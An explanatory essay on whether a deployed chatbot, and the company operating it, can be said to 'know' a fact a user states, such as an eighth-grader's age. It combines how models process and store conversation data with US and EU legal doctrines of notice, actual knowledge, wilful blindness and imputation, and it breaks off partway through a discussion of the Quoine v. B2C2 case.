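# What it means for a deployed model to know a fact about its user

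## What is a deployed model told about its user, and where is the fact kept?

A deployed model is a trained AI system that a company has put into service for other people to use, such as the large language models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People tell these chatbots how old they are, what illnesses they have and what they plan to do, sometimes to get advice that fits and often just in passing. Many legal duties depend on whether somebody knew such a fact, for instance that a customer was a child. If a customer tells a shop assistant her age, it is fairly clear who knows it, but if she types it into a chatbot, the model processes her message, one or more databases store it, and quite possibly no employee ever reads it. Lawyers and computer scientists also mean different things by "know" in this context.

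Suppose a user asks a general-purpose chatbot for help with a history essay. At turn 3 (a turn is one message from the user and the reply to it), the user writes "I'm in eighth grade", which in the United States usually means an age of 13 or 14. The conversation moves on to other topics, and at turn 60 the user asks how to lose ten pounds in a week by fasting. This plan would be risky for an adult and is much more worrying from a 13-year-old. What the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available to users, knew at turn 60 depends partly on where the statement from turn 3 was kept.

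### Tokens, weights and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words that software has turned into numbers. "I'm in eighth grade" comes to roughly half a dozen of them. The model itself consists of a very large collection of numbers, its weights, and a recipe for combining them with the tokens. Each run of the calculation gives a probability for every token that could come next:

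P(next token | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ ; θ)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the tokens so far and θ is the set of weights. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the list and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

Training sets the weights, θ, by repeatedly comparing the model's predictions with the desired output and adjusting θ to reduce the error. When the model answers a user, the calculation only runs forwards to produce a reply, and θ stays the same. This is also practical because the same weights serve many people at once, so an adjustment for one user would affect all of them. The eighth-grader's message therefore doesn't change the weights. The model can continue the conversation only because the chatbot's software supplies the earlier exchange again at turn 4 and every turn after that.

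The list of tokens has a maximum length, called the context window. According to OpenAI's developer guide to prompt caching, a request fills the window in this order: a hidden system message from OpenAI, definitions of the tools the model can call, the application developer's instructions, and then the conversation with any images and tool results. Engineers usually call the standing instructions at the top the "system prompt". Everything in the window when the model answers, including attached files and retrieved memories, is in-context information.

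How can a few words from turn 3 affect an answer at turn 60? While processing tokens, the model computes long lists of intermediate numbers, its activations. In the standard design, every token yields a "key" and a "value" at each layer of the calculation, and each later token yields a "query". The model compares the query q with the keys k of the tokens before it, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions:

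share of token i = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

where d is the length of a key. If the fasting question produces queries that match the keys from "eighth grade", the values from those words flow into the reply. If the match is poor, their share may be close to zero, and the statement can be present in the context with next to no effect on the answer. The formula guarantees neither outcome.

Operators save some of the keys and values because recomputing all of them at every turn would be wasteful. The cache that OpenAI describes holds these arrays of numbers, not the tokens themselves, so an employee who opened it would not find a sentence about school. On newer models, entries last at least 30 minutes by default, or at least 12 hours if the developer pays for it. Some older models can keep them for up to 24 hours.

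### One message on its way through the product

When the eighth-grader presses "send", the app passes the message and its associated account to the operator's servers, where software adds the message to the context. Sixty turns of ordinary chat would probably fit in any current model's context window, but developers often shorten long contexts to save money. They can cut off the oldest turns (truncation) or replace them with a condensed version (compaction). If the condensed version mentioned a history essay but left out the school year, the model's input at turn 60 would no longer indicate the user's age, though the operator's database would still hold the original words.

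A copy may also go into a memory store, a database from which software feeds facts into later conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists sources that include past chats, saved memories, the user's custom instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail. The product does not search all of these for every response. Users can view a summary of what it holds, but the summary may be incomplete. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes how Claude saves memories as separate topics during a chat and, by default, does not store health and other sensitive subjects. Under that default, a store might keep the school year and omit the fasting, though it is hard to tell from a list of examples exactly which remarks about school would be excluded.

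OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, by contrast, tells users to delete a past chat if they want Gemini to stop personalising from it.

ChatGPT has another store that users do not control through the memory settings. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) introduces "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises in a later chat. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and it is unclear whether a request for a crash diet would count.

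Meanwhile, other programs score the text. A safety classifier is a model, usually much smaller than the chatbot, that sorts messages into categories such as "threat of violence" or "no concern". Anthropic runs classifiers on both the user's prompts and the model's replies. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) also lists reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material). When one of these systems marks a conversation or account, it creates a record, called a flag, outside the conversation. The model that writes the answer at turn 60 has access to the flag only if the operator's software passes it on.

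Then there is the log, the stored record of the conversation and of what the system did with it. The user can usually read the visible part, the chat history. Logs can hold more than that: Google also collects information about the steps its systems take to produce a reply, including "model thinking steps". How long the text survives varies a lot between companies, as one can see by setting Google's notice beside OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

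| Company and product | Saved chat | After the user deletes it | Temporary or incognito chat | What may last longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Until the user or a workspace policy deletes it | Gone within 30 days | Up to 30 days | Chats under security or legal obligations; chats already stripped of identity |
| Anthropic, Claude consumer plans | As long as "reasonably necessary" | Gone within 30 days | Not in the chat history | Flagged chats up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |
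| Google, Gemini | 18 months by default | Gone, unless a reviewer has read it | 72 hours | Chats that reviewers have read, up to 3 years |

Under the Claude figures, the company can keep a classifier's score that marks a conversation as rule-breaking for five years after the conversation itself is gone. It would then have no text to check the score against.

Few of these messages reach a human reader. At OpenAI, trained staff assess a conversation after an automated system flags it. They also look at the surrounding exchange and at patterns over time, so a reviewer checking turn 60 could well come across turn 3. Google has people read a subset of chats, both to improve its products and to enforce its rules. It disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, so one of those reviewers could read "I'm in eighth grade" and have no way of telling whose account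 it came from.

Many businesses build chatbots on a model they rent from its maker, so the maker may also have a copy of the fact. Some of these businesses used Claude under agreements by which Anthropic retained no data, but Anthropic now requires them to turn retention on before they can use its most capable models. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days on every platform that offers them, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. A young user who tells a homework app her age may therefore also be telling the model's maker, a company she may never have heard of.

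Training is a later, separate use of the text. If a Claude user allows it, Anthropic may keep chats in de-identified form for up to five years to train future models. Deleting a chat keeps it out of later training but does not undo training already done. What users write can therefore change a model's weights, but only months later and in a different model. One child's remark about school, without a name attached, is very unlikely to teach that model anything about that child.

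### How a fact gets in

A stated fact is one the user wrote, such as "I'm in eighth grade." That sentence gives only a school year, but the user's age is easy to work out from it. An inferred fact can only be concluded from cues. If the user had never mentioned a school year but had asked about a locker combination, a strict homeroom teacher and a parent's bedtime rule, most adults reading the conversation would have guessed that the user was a child.

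Operators make such guesses automatically. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a system that considers the general topics a user discusses, the times of day the account is active and the account's age. It can classify someone as under 18 even when the birth date on the account indicates an adult. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) also lists the user's stated age among the signals, and commits the company to providing the safer experience when it is unsure. The teen version of ChatGPT restricts content that promotes "unhealthy dieting", so an account classified as under 18 could get a more guarded answer at turn 60 even if turn 3 had never happened.

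An operator can act on a label of this kind without putting it in the model's context. It can add a line about the user's age to the system prompt, where the model processes it like any other text, or it can switch on filters outside the model. If it uses only the filters, the product treats the user as a child, but the model computes its reply from a context that doesn't include the user's age.

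An operator can also learn a user's age from another company. According to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*, new laws in certain US states require app stores to verify ages and share the result with app developers, and Anthropic uses this signal to turn minors away from Claude, which is for adults only. The operator has the information before the user types anything, and the model never runs for minors who are turned away. Operators can also use signals from inside the product. Gizmodo reported in 2026 that Anthropic had announced the previous December that it would begin flagging Claude users it suspected of being under 18.

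Finally, software can recall a fact from a memory store. Suppose the eighth-grader had mentioned school in March and asked about fasting in a new chat in May. The model would have the school year in its context only if the memory software had saved it and then retrieved it as relevant to the question about fasting.

### Six questions about turn 60

Asking whether "the chatbot knew" the user was about 13 runs together several questions that can have different answers.

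1. Was the fact received? That is, were the words from turn 3, or a summary or memory that preserved them, among the tokens the model processed at turn 60?
2. Was it represented? A fact is represented when the model's activations carry information about it beyond what the wording alone gives away. The phrase "eighth grade" might lead to activations that distinguish young users from older ones, or to little more than a trace of the phrase.
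3. Was it used? Change turn 3 to "I'm a retired teacher", hold everything else fixed, and see whether the model's answer at turn 60 changes.
4. Did a classifier flag it? A classifier may catch the fasting request and miss the age, or the other way round.
5. Did a person see it, and if so, did that person see turn 3 and turn 60 together?
6. Does the operator legally know it? That depends on legal rules, some of which can treat a company as knowing what none of its staff has read.

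A cautious reply at turn 60 would not show whether the model used the user's age, since it might warn any user against fasting for a week. A reckless reply could mean that the age had dropped out of the context, or that it was still there and made no difference.

Some evidence suggests that the second kind of failure is common enough to matter. In internal tests on long conversations written to imitate high-risk situations, OpenAI found that new training and safety measures improved safe responses by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases where the danger was to other people. According to the company, the model more often recognised that an earlier part of a conversation had changed the meaning of a later request. If the earlier messages were still in the context, as seems likely for tests within a single conversation, the older versions had received the warning signs and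 quite often answered as though they had not. OpenAI does not give the starting rate, so we cannot calculate how often this happened. The tests also concern suicide and violence, not diets, and they measure only the replies, so they do not show whether the older versions failed to represent the danger or represented it and did not use it.

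## What does the law mean by knowing, having notice and having reason to know?

Whether the operator legally knows the user's age at turn 60 depends first on the wording of the law. Some duties begin when a company "knows" a fact, others when it "received notice", "had reason to know" or "should have known". American law has roughly six such standards. From the least actual awareness to the most, they are a notification received, inquiry notice, reason to know, should have known, wilful blindness and actual knowledge. The order is only approximate, because "should have known" can cover someone who was aware of nothing if they had a duty to find out.

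The standards are easier to compare on a single set of technical facts, chosen here to most favour saying "the model knew". Suppose everyone agrees that at turn 60 the model received "I'm in eighth grade", represented the user's youth and used it in the reply. The whole conversation is in the log, but no classifier flagged it and no employee has read any of it. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its agents learn in the course of their work, a rule set out in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of judge-made law. Whether software can take the place of a human agent is a separate problem, so for now only the awareness of the operator's staff counts.

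### Notice without awareness

Most American law on sales and similar dealings follows the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states have enacted with small variations. New York's version of section 1-202, *Notice; Knowledge* (New York State Senate, 2014), distinguishes notice from knowledge. It defines "knowledge" as actual knowledge. A person has "notice" of a fact if they actually know it, have received a notification of it, or have reason to know it from all the facts and circumstances known to them at the time.

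A person receives a notification when someone delivers it in a reasonable form, either to the place of business through which the parties made their contract or to another place that the recipient holds out for such communications. The sender only has to take the steps reasonably required to inform the other person in the ordinary course, "whether or not the other person actually comes to know of it". A buyer who writes to the seller's complaints address about a broken machine has therefore notified the seller, even if nobody opens the letter.

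Section 1.04(4) of the Restatement has much the same list, but adds that a person has notice of a fact they should know in order to fulfil a duty owed to someone else. Under section 3.07, which appears in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, the death of a principal (the person for whom an agent acts) ends the agent's actual authority only when the agent has notice of the death. Suppose a letter announcing the death reaches the agent's office at nine, and at ten the agent sells the principal's car before opening the letter. If the letter was an effective notification, the agent had notice and no longer had actual authority to sell.

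Inquiry notice, by contrast, requires the person to be aware of facts that would lead a reasonable person to investigate. It often comes up in disputes over time limits for lawsuits. In *Merck & Co. v. Reynolds* (2010), investors accused the drug company of misleading them about its painkiller Vioxx. Merck argued that time started running when warning signs would have led a diligent investor to investigate. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that under the statute at issue the time limit started when a diligent investor would have found the relevant facts, which can be much later.

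### Reason to know, and what one should have known

Someone with reason to know already has the necessary facts and only has to draw the conclusion. A reviewer who read "I'm in eighth grade" but didn't think about how old eighth-graders are would have reason to know that the user was about 13.

Copyright law has a similar standard. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) protects websites from liability for what their users upload, as long as the site has no actual knowledge of infringing material and is not aware of facts that make the infringement "apparent", which lawyers call "red flag" knowledge. The Second Circuit's *Viacom Int'l, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012), an appeal court's decision about some 79,000 clips on YouTube, explains how the two differ. Actual knowledge is subjective and depends on whether the provider really knew. Red flag knowledge is partly objective. The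 provider must itself be aware of the facts, but the court then considers whether they would have made the infringement obvious to a reasonable person, even if the provider didn't recognize it. If nobody at the company has seen the facts, the company doesn't have red flag knowledge, even if the infringement would have been obvious to anyone who looked.

"Should have known" presupposes a duty to find out. If someone fails to learn what a reasonably diligent person would have learned, the law treats them as knowing it, and this is called constructive knowledge. In *Anjou v. Boston Elevated Railway* (1911), a passenger slipped on a banana peel on a station platform. No evidence showed that any employee had noticed the peel, but it was dry, gritty and trampled flat. The Massachusetts court held that a jury could infer that it had been there for a considerable time, and that employees doing their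 job would have seen and removed it. The case would have been much weaker if the peel had been fresh, because employees would have had less time to find it.

By analogy, fifty-seven turns is quite a long time for "eighth grade" to remain in a conversation. But the railway had a duty to look after its platform, and that length of time helps the user only if the operator had a comparable duty to check the conversation.

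### Wilful blindness

In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that FindLaw reprints, the Supreme Court set the test for cases where somebody suspects the truth and arranges not to find out. SEB, a French company, held an American patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong that had no American patent markings and copied everything but the cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him about the copying. He failed to find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began selling its copies to a company in the United States.

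SEB's claim required proof that Pentalpha knew the sales it encouraged would infringe a patent. No direct evidence showed that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998, when it learned that SEB had sued its American customer. SEB won anyway, because the Court accepted wilful blindness in place of knowledge. The test has two parts:

1. The defendant must subjectively believe that there is a high probability that the fact exists.
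2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

The lower court had required only "deliberate indifference to a known risk". The Supreme Court found this too weak, because a known risk may be well below a high probability and indifference requires no active effort to avoid the truth. Recklessness and negligence are not enough either. The most damaging evidence against Pentalpha was that it withheld information from the lawyer. The justices could see no motive for this other than to make a later denial plausible.

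Justice Kennedy dissented alone. He wrote, "Willful blindness is not knowledge", and argued that judges should not stretch a statute by analogy. Somebody can think it highly probable that a product infringes a patent and still conclude that it does not. Kennedy also doubted that wilfully blind people are always as blameworthy as people who know, suggesting that this may depend on their reasons for staying blind. This seems a fair worry for chatbots. An operator might keep its staff out of users' conversations to protect privacy, or to avoid finding children there, and the two policies could look identical from outside. The majority's test handles some of these cases, because an operator with no belief about a particular user does not meet the first part of the test, whatever its motives. The test is less helpful where an operator suspects something and also has a respectable reason not to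 look.

### Actual knowledge

Actual knowledge requires real awareness. The best illustration is the Supreme Court's *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee et al. v. Sulyma* (2020), a case about a message that was sent but not read. Christopher Sulyma worked at Intel from 2010 to 2012 and had money in two of its retirement plans. In 2015 he sued the plans' managers for putting too much of it into hedge funds and other alternative investments. The law gave him six years from the alleged breach to sue, but only three from the date he gained "actual knowledge" of it. The managers argued that he was too late because they had told him about the investments more than three years earlier.

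They had told Sulyma more than once. An email in November 2011 directed him to a notice on a website that broke his fund down into stocks, bonds, hedge funds and commodities. Records showed that he had visited the site repeatedly. Sulyma testified that he did not remember reviewing the disclosures and had been unaware of the hedge funds while he worked at Intel.

The Court decided unanimously for Sulyma. It held that a person who is not aware of a fact does not have actual knowledge of it, "however close at hand the fact might be". The managers had argued that Sulyma "had" the knowledge in the disclosures once he received them, because he could get it with reasonable effort. The justices answered that this would turn actual knowledge into constructive knowledge. Elsewhere in the same statute, Congress had written "acquired or should have acquired actual knowledge", so it knew how to include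 both kinds of knowledge.

The Secretary of Labor can also sue plan managers, and the Department of Labor receives a great many reports from retirement plans every year. The government warned that the Secretary would struggle to sue in time if the law treated every fact in those reports as something the Secretary actually knew. The Court took this as one more reason to doubt the managers' reading of the statute. An operator with millions of unread conversations could make a similar argument.

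Under the decision, people cannot avoid a finding of actual knowledge just by denying it. A court can infer awareness from circumstantial evidence, and the justices mentioned electronic records showing that someone viewed a disclosure and signs that the person acted on it. They also left open arguments based on wilful blindness. In the eighth-grader's case, the records would show that software processed the message and that no employee opened it, which falls short of proving that a person was aware of it.

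### Knowing in general and knowing about this user

Operators may be certain that children use their products without knowing which users are children. The best-known case on this distinction involved YouTube, whose employees had estimated that 75 to 80% of all streams on the site contained copyrighted material. The Second Circuit held that such estimates could not, on their own, show knowledge of particular infringements. A site that gains knowledge of infringing material has to remove it promptly, which it can't do without knowing which clips to remove.

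The plaintiffs also had internal messages about particular videos. In March 2006 Jawed Karim, a YouTube founder, listed well-known shows whose clips were still on the site and recommended removing content that was "blatantly illegal". In another exchange the founders discussed whether to leave up a CNN clip of a space shuttle, and Karim thought it was fine for the time being. The court sent the case back because a reasonable jury could conclude from these messages that YouTube knew of specific infringements. It did not find that YouTube had known, and it was unclear whether the clips in the messages were among those in the lawsuit.

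The court also held that wilful blindness can show knowledge of specific infringements, even though the DMCA does not require sites to monitor uploads. However, it is hard to establish wilful blindness from general awareness. Suppose 5% of an operator's users are under 18. The operator can be sure that it serves minors, but the chance that any given account belongs to one is only 5%, which is not a high probability. Anyone who read turn 3 would think this user far more likely to be a minor, but nobody has read it.

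The court's reason for requiring specific knowledge is not fully convincing for chatbots. YouTube had to know which clip to remove, but an operator that knows only that some of its users are children can make the model more cautious with everyone on topics such as week-long fasts. A duty to take such precautions would not require knowledge of any particular user, although a duty to delete one child's data would.

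The Supreme Court dealt with general awareness in *Twitter v. Taamneh*. A member of the terrorist group ISIS had killed Nawras Alassaf in an attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul, and his family sued several social media companies under a statute that covers anyone who aids an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". According to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court held that aiding and abetting means conscious, voluntary and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing. The family alleged that ISIS used the companies' platforms and that the companies did little to stop it. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* reports that these allegations were not enough. The family needed to show more than knowledge of a particular item; they also had to connect the companies'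 conduct to the attack itself.

In 2025 the Court applied similar reasoning when it rejected Mexico's suit against American gun manufacturers. The law firm Weil (2025) points out that both cases ended on a motion to dismiss. The plaintiffs therefore lost before they could demand internal documents, which matters because internal messages kept the YouTube case going. A family that can allege only that an operator knew about dangerous conversations in general might never find out whether the operator's staff had discussed the conversation in question. Still, *Taamneh* concerns help with somebody else's wrongdoing, so it offers little guidance on a claim that a chatbot's own answer harmed its user.

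### When a notice counts as knowledge

An unread disclosure did not give Sulyma actual knowledge, but a legislature can write a law under which an unread message counts as actual knowledge. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) comes close to being such a law. Article 6 protects hosts, companies that store information for their users, from liability for illegal content if they have no actual knowledge of it. To be protected from a claim for damages, a host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A host that gains such knowledge or awareness must quickly remove the content or disable access to it.

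Article 16 requires hosts to give everyone an easy electronic way to report specific items. Under its third paragraph, a report counts as giving the host actual knowledge or awareness of the item if a diligent host could recognise from the report, without a detailed legal examination, that the item is illegal. This test does not mention whether an employee opened the report, so a host that leaves a clear, precise report in an unread inbox risks losing its protection. The DMCA has a similar effect, since a valid takedown notice triggers the duty to remove material whether or not the notice counts as knowledge.

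The European legislators were more lenient about what software does by itself. Under Recital 22, part of the explanatory preamble, a provider does not have knowledge merely because it is generally aware that its service also stores illegal content. Automatically indexing uploads, or recommending them according to users' preferences, is also not enough to give the provider specific knowledge of illegal content. This second rule is probably the closest any of these texts comes to the chatbot's situation, because the software has processed the content and even acted on it.

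Applying either article directly to turn 3 would be a stretch. Being 13 is not illegal content, the user was not reporting anything, and it is unsettled whether a chatbot's operator counts as a host. But a legislature could borrow Article 16's drafting technique and provide that when a user states an age in a chat, the operator knows it from that moment. No court would then need to find out who had read the message. Children's privacy laws have their own standards.

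### One conversation under six standards

With the technical facts fixed as above, the operator's position at turn 60 looks roughly like this:

| Standard | Does the operator meet it for the user's age? | A change that could alter the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Notification received | Arguable | The operator tells users to report their age on a separate form |
| Inquiry notice | No, since no employee has seen anything to inquire into | An employee reads a complaint that this user seems very young |
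| Reason to know | No | An employee reads turn 3 and misses its meaning |
| Should have known | Only if the operator had a duty to check | A statute requires checks that would have caught turn 3 |
| Wilful blindness | No | A manager strongly suspects that this user is a child and cancels a check to avoid finding out |
| Actual knowledge | No | An employee reads turn 3 and realises that the user is about 13 |

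None of the changes in the last column alters the model, which could process the same tokens, compute the same activations and give the same answer in every row. But several rows would change at once if courts treated what the model registers as the operator's own awareness. The operator would then have reason to know the user's age, and perhaps actual knowledge of it.

The first row is the hardest to decide. The eighth-grader typed her school year into the only place where the product invites users to write, and operators encourage people to include personal details there. But she mentioned it to get help with an essay, and a passing remark probably doesn't count as taking reasonable steps to inform a company of one's age. The commercial code was also written for business dealings, so it is at most an analogy. A parent who reported the child's age through the operator's help page would have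 a much better argument.

Lawmakers use more than one standard partly to be fair to the person who stands to lose by knowing. Sulyma, an employee, would have lost up to three years in which to sue because of documents that many people would not read. The strict meaning of "actual knowledge" protected him. It would also protect an operator from duties towards a child, which is much less sympathetic, but courts can't easily give the phrase one meaning for employees and another for companies.

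The burden of finding out also matters. A business can usually open its own post more easily than every sender can prove that somebody read it, so a rule based on delivery makes sense for commercial notices. Searching everything that users upload is much more work, and Congress spared websites that burden in the DMCA. The balance is less clear for chatbots. Having people read every conversation would be slow and would seriously intrude on privacy, but operators such as OpenAI and Anthropic already run automated classifiers over conversations. Adding a check for stated ages would probably cost them little, though someone would still have to deal with its mistakes.

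If only actual knowledge counts, the law can reward a company for not looking. The doctrine of wilful blindness covers some of these companies, but not one that never got around to building a check. An actual-knowledge rule can even penalise the more careful company. Karim's report recommended taking illegal clips down, and it became evidence that YouTube knew about them. Similarly, an operator whose staff review more conversations will learn of more children and take on more duties than a competitor that reviews none. A "should have known" standard removes the competitor's advantage, but it requires a court or regulator to decide how much checking a reasonable operator would do.

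## Does a company know what its chatbot has been told?

A company can know something only through the people or things that work for it. So far only the operator's staff have counted, and none of them had read turn 3. But the software had processed it, so the operator might know the eighth-grader's age if the law treated the software's information as the company's own. Courts and legislatures already have several rules for deciding what an organisation knows, though most were developed for clerks, letters and much simpler programs. Legal scholars have proposed a few more for AI.

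### What an agent knows

The rule that treats a company as knowing what its agents learn is called imputation. Section 5.03 of the Restatement covers any fact that an agent knows or has reason to know, if it is material to the agent's duties. The American Law Institute reports that a federal appeals court relied on this section in a dispute over roof shingles. The manufacturer, Tamko, had printed its terms of sale on the packaging. The homeowners had not seen it, but their roofers had opened it, and the court held the homeowners to the terms.

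The law can treat a person as knowing what her agent knows, a rule called imputation. DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, explains it with an art collector whose agent buys land for a museum. Before the sale closes, the agent learns that another woman has an unrecorded claim on the land, and he doesn't tell the collector. Under imputation, the collector takes the land subject to that claim, just as if she had known about it. DeMott, who was in charge of drafting the Restatement, points out that agents often have reasons to withhold bad news. This one might lose his fee if the deal fell through, or he might sense that the collector would rather not hear. The woman with the claim would struggle to prove such a private understanding, and imputation means she doesn't have to.

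This reasoning applies quite well to chatbots. If a pupil told a human tutor employed by a homework service "I'm in eighth grade", the service would very likely have notice that its customer was about 13. It would be strange if the service could lose that notice by replacing the tutor with a program.

A chatbot cannot be a company's legal agent because an agent has to be a person. According to Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, the Restatement's comments describe a computer program as "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" and class it as an instrument of whoever uses it. Kleinberger's textbook on agency law (2011) applies the same rule to programs that serve as intermediaries. Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that the rule exists because agency requires consent, duties of loyalty and a shared understanding between two legal persons. A chatbot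 cannot owe its operator a duty to pass on what users write, and the operator cannot sue it for failing to do so.

Powell finds the Restatement's view of programs out of date. It describes only the programs of its time, and it relies on an article from 2000 about machines that simply followed their programming. Powell argues that systems able to handle unexpected events should count as persons for the purposes of agency law. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, take nearly the opposite view. They regard AI agents as software, and use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. An operator could, for example, build a system that reliably passes an age stated in a chat to whoever has to act on it. This seems more practical, because testing whether software passes on a fact is easier than testing an agent's discretion. But it leaves open what the law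 should do about an operator that never builds such a system. In DeMott's terms, that operator looks rather like a collector who has let her agent know that she doesn't want to hear about claims on the land.

Even a court willing to treat software as an agent would have to decide which agent had learned the fact. American courts mostly impute an agent's knowledge to the principal wherever the agent learned it, on the theory that nobody can divide a mind into compartments. Software is easy to divide, since one model serves many separate conversations. If the agent were the model as a whole, the operator would be treated in every conversation as knowing what users had written in all the others. If each conversation were a separate agent, the agent in a new chat in May would never have received the remark from March, unless memory software passed it on. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and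 Salib, 2026) shows how much worse this can get when one instruction sets off many copies that work with other companies' models. The paper proposes a new kind of corporation, owned by humans and run by AIs, so that the law has a definite party to hold responsible. The proposal is designed for AI agents that do business, and it wouldn't by itself settle which chats the corporation remembers.

Imputation also has exceptions. *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein 2013) describes one for knowledge that an agent gains through conduct entirely against the principal's interests. An operator could rarely use it, since a chatbot that gives a bad answer about fasting is still serving the operator's customers. The exception for confidential information matters more. DeMott cites a case in which a court refused to impute to an employer what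 the company doctor had learned in confidence from employees. An operator that promises users privacy could try a similar argument. That argument would be weaker if the user wanted the operator to know, because the confidence exists for her benefit.

These difficulties don't arise once a human reviewer reads turn 3. The reviewer is the operator's agent, so if users' ages matter to the reviewer's job, the operator has notice. The Federal Trade Commission's guidance on staff who see a child's post is much the same. But only what the reviewer knows is imputed to the operator, so if the reviewer can't see whose account it is, the operator has no notice about this particular user.

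### What the company's computers have received

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, a company can receive an electronic record even if nobody there knows it has arrived. The record counts as received under section 15 when it enters a system that the company uses for records of that type and can retrieve it from, in a form the system can process. Section 14 allows two companies' programs to make a binding contract with each other even if no human reviews the terms.

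Turn 3 fits the test for receipt fairly well, since the operator's software could process and retrieve it. This strengthens the argument that the operator received a notification, but it doesn't make a passing remark a reasonable way to give one.

Receiving a message is far from knowing what it says. The drafters compared section 15 to a posted notice that the recipient never reads, and they wanted to stop people from avoiding receipt by leaving messages on a server. They left the effect of a received message to other laws. Even a record that the recipient cannot understand may count as received. An automatic acknowledgement proves that something arrived, but not that its content matched what the sender sent.

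If a contract lets a customer cancel by giving notice before midnight, an email that arrives at 11:50 cancels it even if nobody reads the email until morning. But if a duty begins only when the company *knows* something, the email's arrival shows only that the company could have known it from 11:50.

Section 14 doesn't resolve the question either. The drafters explained that when machines make a contract, the necessary intention comes from how people programmed and used them. But while a company can intend in advance to accept every order that meets certain conditions, it can't know in advance that a particular customer will turn out to be 13.

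### What reasonable routines would have delivered

In a large organisation, a warning may reach one department while another makes the decision that depends on it. Section 1-202(f) of the Uniform Commercial Code covers this situation. It appears in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *2007 Minnesota Statutes* (2007), and the West Virginia Legislature has also enacted it. Notice received by an organisation takes effect for a transaction when it comes to the attention of the individual conducting that transaction or, if the organisation was careless, when it would have done so with due diligence. Due diligence means having reasonable routines for passing on significant information, and reasonable compliance with them.

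Suppose a bank's mailroom receives a letter on Monday saying that a cheque is stolen, and a teller at another branch pays the cheque on Thursday. If reasonable routines would have got the warning to the teller by Wednesday, the bank had notice on Thursday, even if the teller had not yet received the warning. But an employee has to pass information on only if doing so is part of their regular duties, or if they have reason to know of the transaction and that the information would materially affect it.

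A chatbot's software has routines of this kind, such as the one that condenses long conversations. If that routine dropped the user's school year before turn 60, significant information did not get through to where the product needed it. A court might well find the routine unreasonable, at least in a product that many children use.

The section's wording works against the eighth-grader because it refers to an *individual* conducting the transaction, and no individual is conducting anything at turn 60. It also covers only notice that the organisation has already received, so she would first have to show that the organisation was notified. It may still be the most useful existing rule as an analogy. A court could ask whether reasonable routines would have brought turn 3 to the attention of somebody responsible for young users, without deciding whether software knows things. The court would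 still have to decide how much checking is reasonable.

### What the employees know between them

Sometimes several employees each know part of a fact and none knows the whole. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, and a customer repeatedly took out more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than the limit. The trial judge told the jury to add together what the bank's employees knew about the withdrawals and the reporting rule. The jury convicted the bank, and the appeals court upheld the instruction. The court reasoned, in a passage that Mukherjee and Chang quote, that corporations "compartmentalize knowledge" and that a corporation's knowledge is the sum of the parts.

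Suppose one employee of the operator checks age labels and sees that an account probably belongs to a child. A colleague who reviews health-related flags sees that the same account asked about a week-long fast. Neither knows that a child is asking how to fast, but on the bank's theory the operator does. The theory only combines what employees know, so it does not show that the operator knew this in the original version of turn 60, where the information was in a database and no employee had read any of it.

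Critics object that combining employees' knowledge can attribute to a company a state of mind that nobody in it ever had. We usually blame people for acting with knowledge because they could have stopped once they knew. If two clerks each know one harmless-looking fact, neither has had that chance. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to accept collective knowledge as proof of fraud by a government contractor, Science Applications International Corporation. The court regarded the doctrine as a loose form of constructive knowledge, which the fraud statute did not allow.

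But without some such doctrine, a company could protect itself by splitting up information. As with wilful blindness, the reason for keeping the facts apart should probably matter a good deal. In the bank's case, the jury also had to find that the bank had acted wilfully, and the appeals court pointed to the bank's indifference to the reporting rules.

### What the programmers had in mind

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whose knowledge counts when programs trade with each other. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017 a fault cut the exchange off from outside market prices. B2C2's program used its fallback price and sold about 309 ether at roughly 250 times their market value. Quoine reversed the trades. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake. That defence depended on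 whether B2C2 had known about the mistake, but no human at B2C2 had been involved in the sales.

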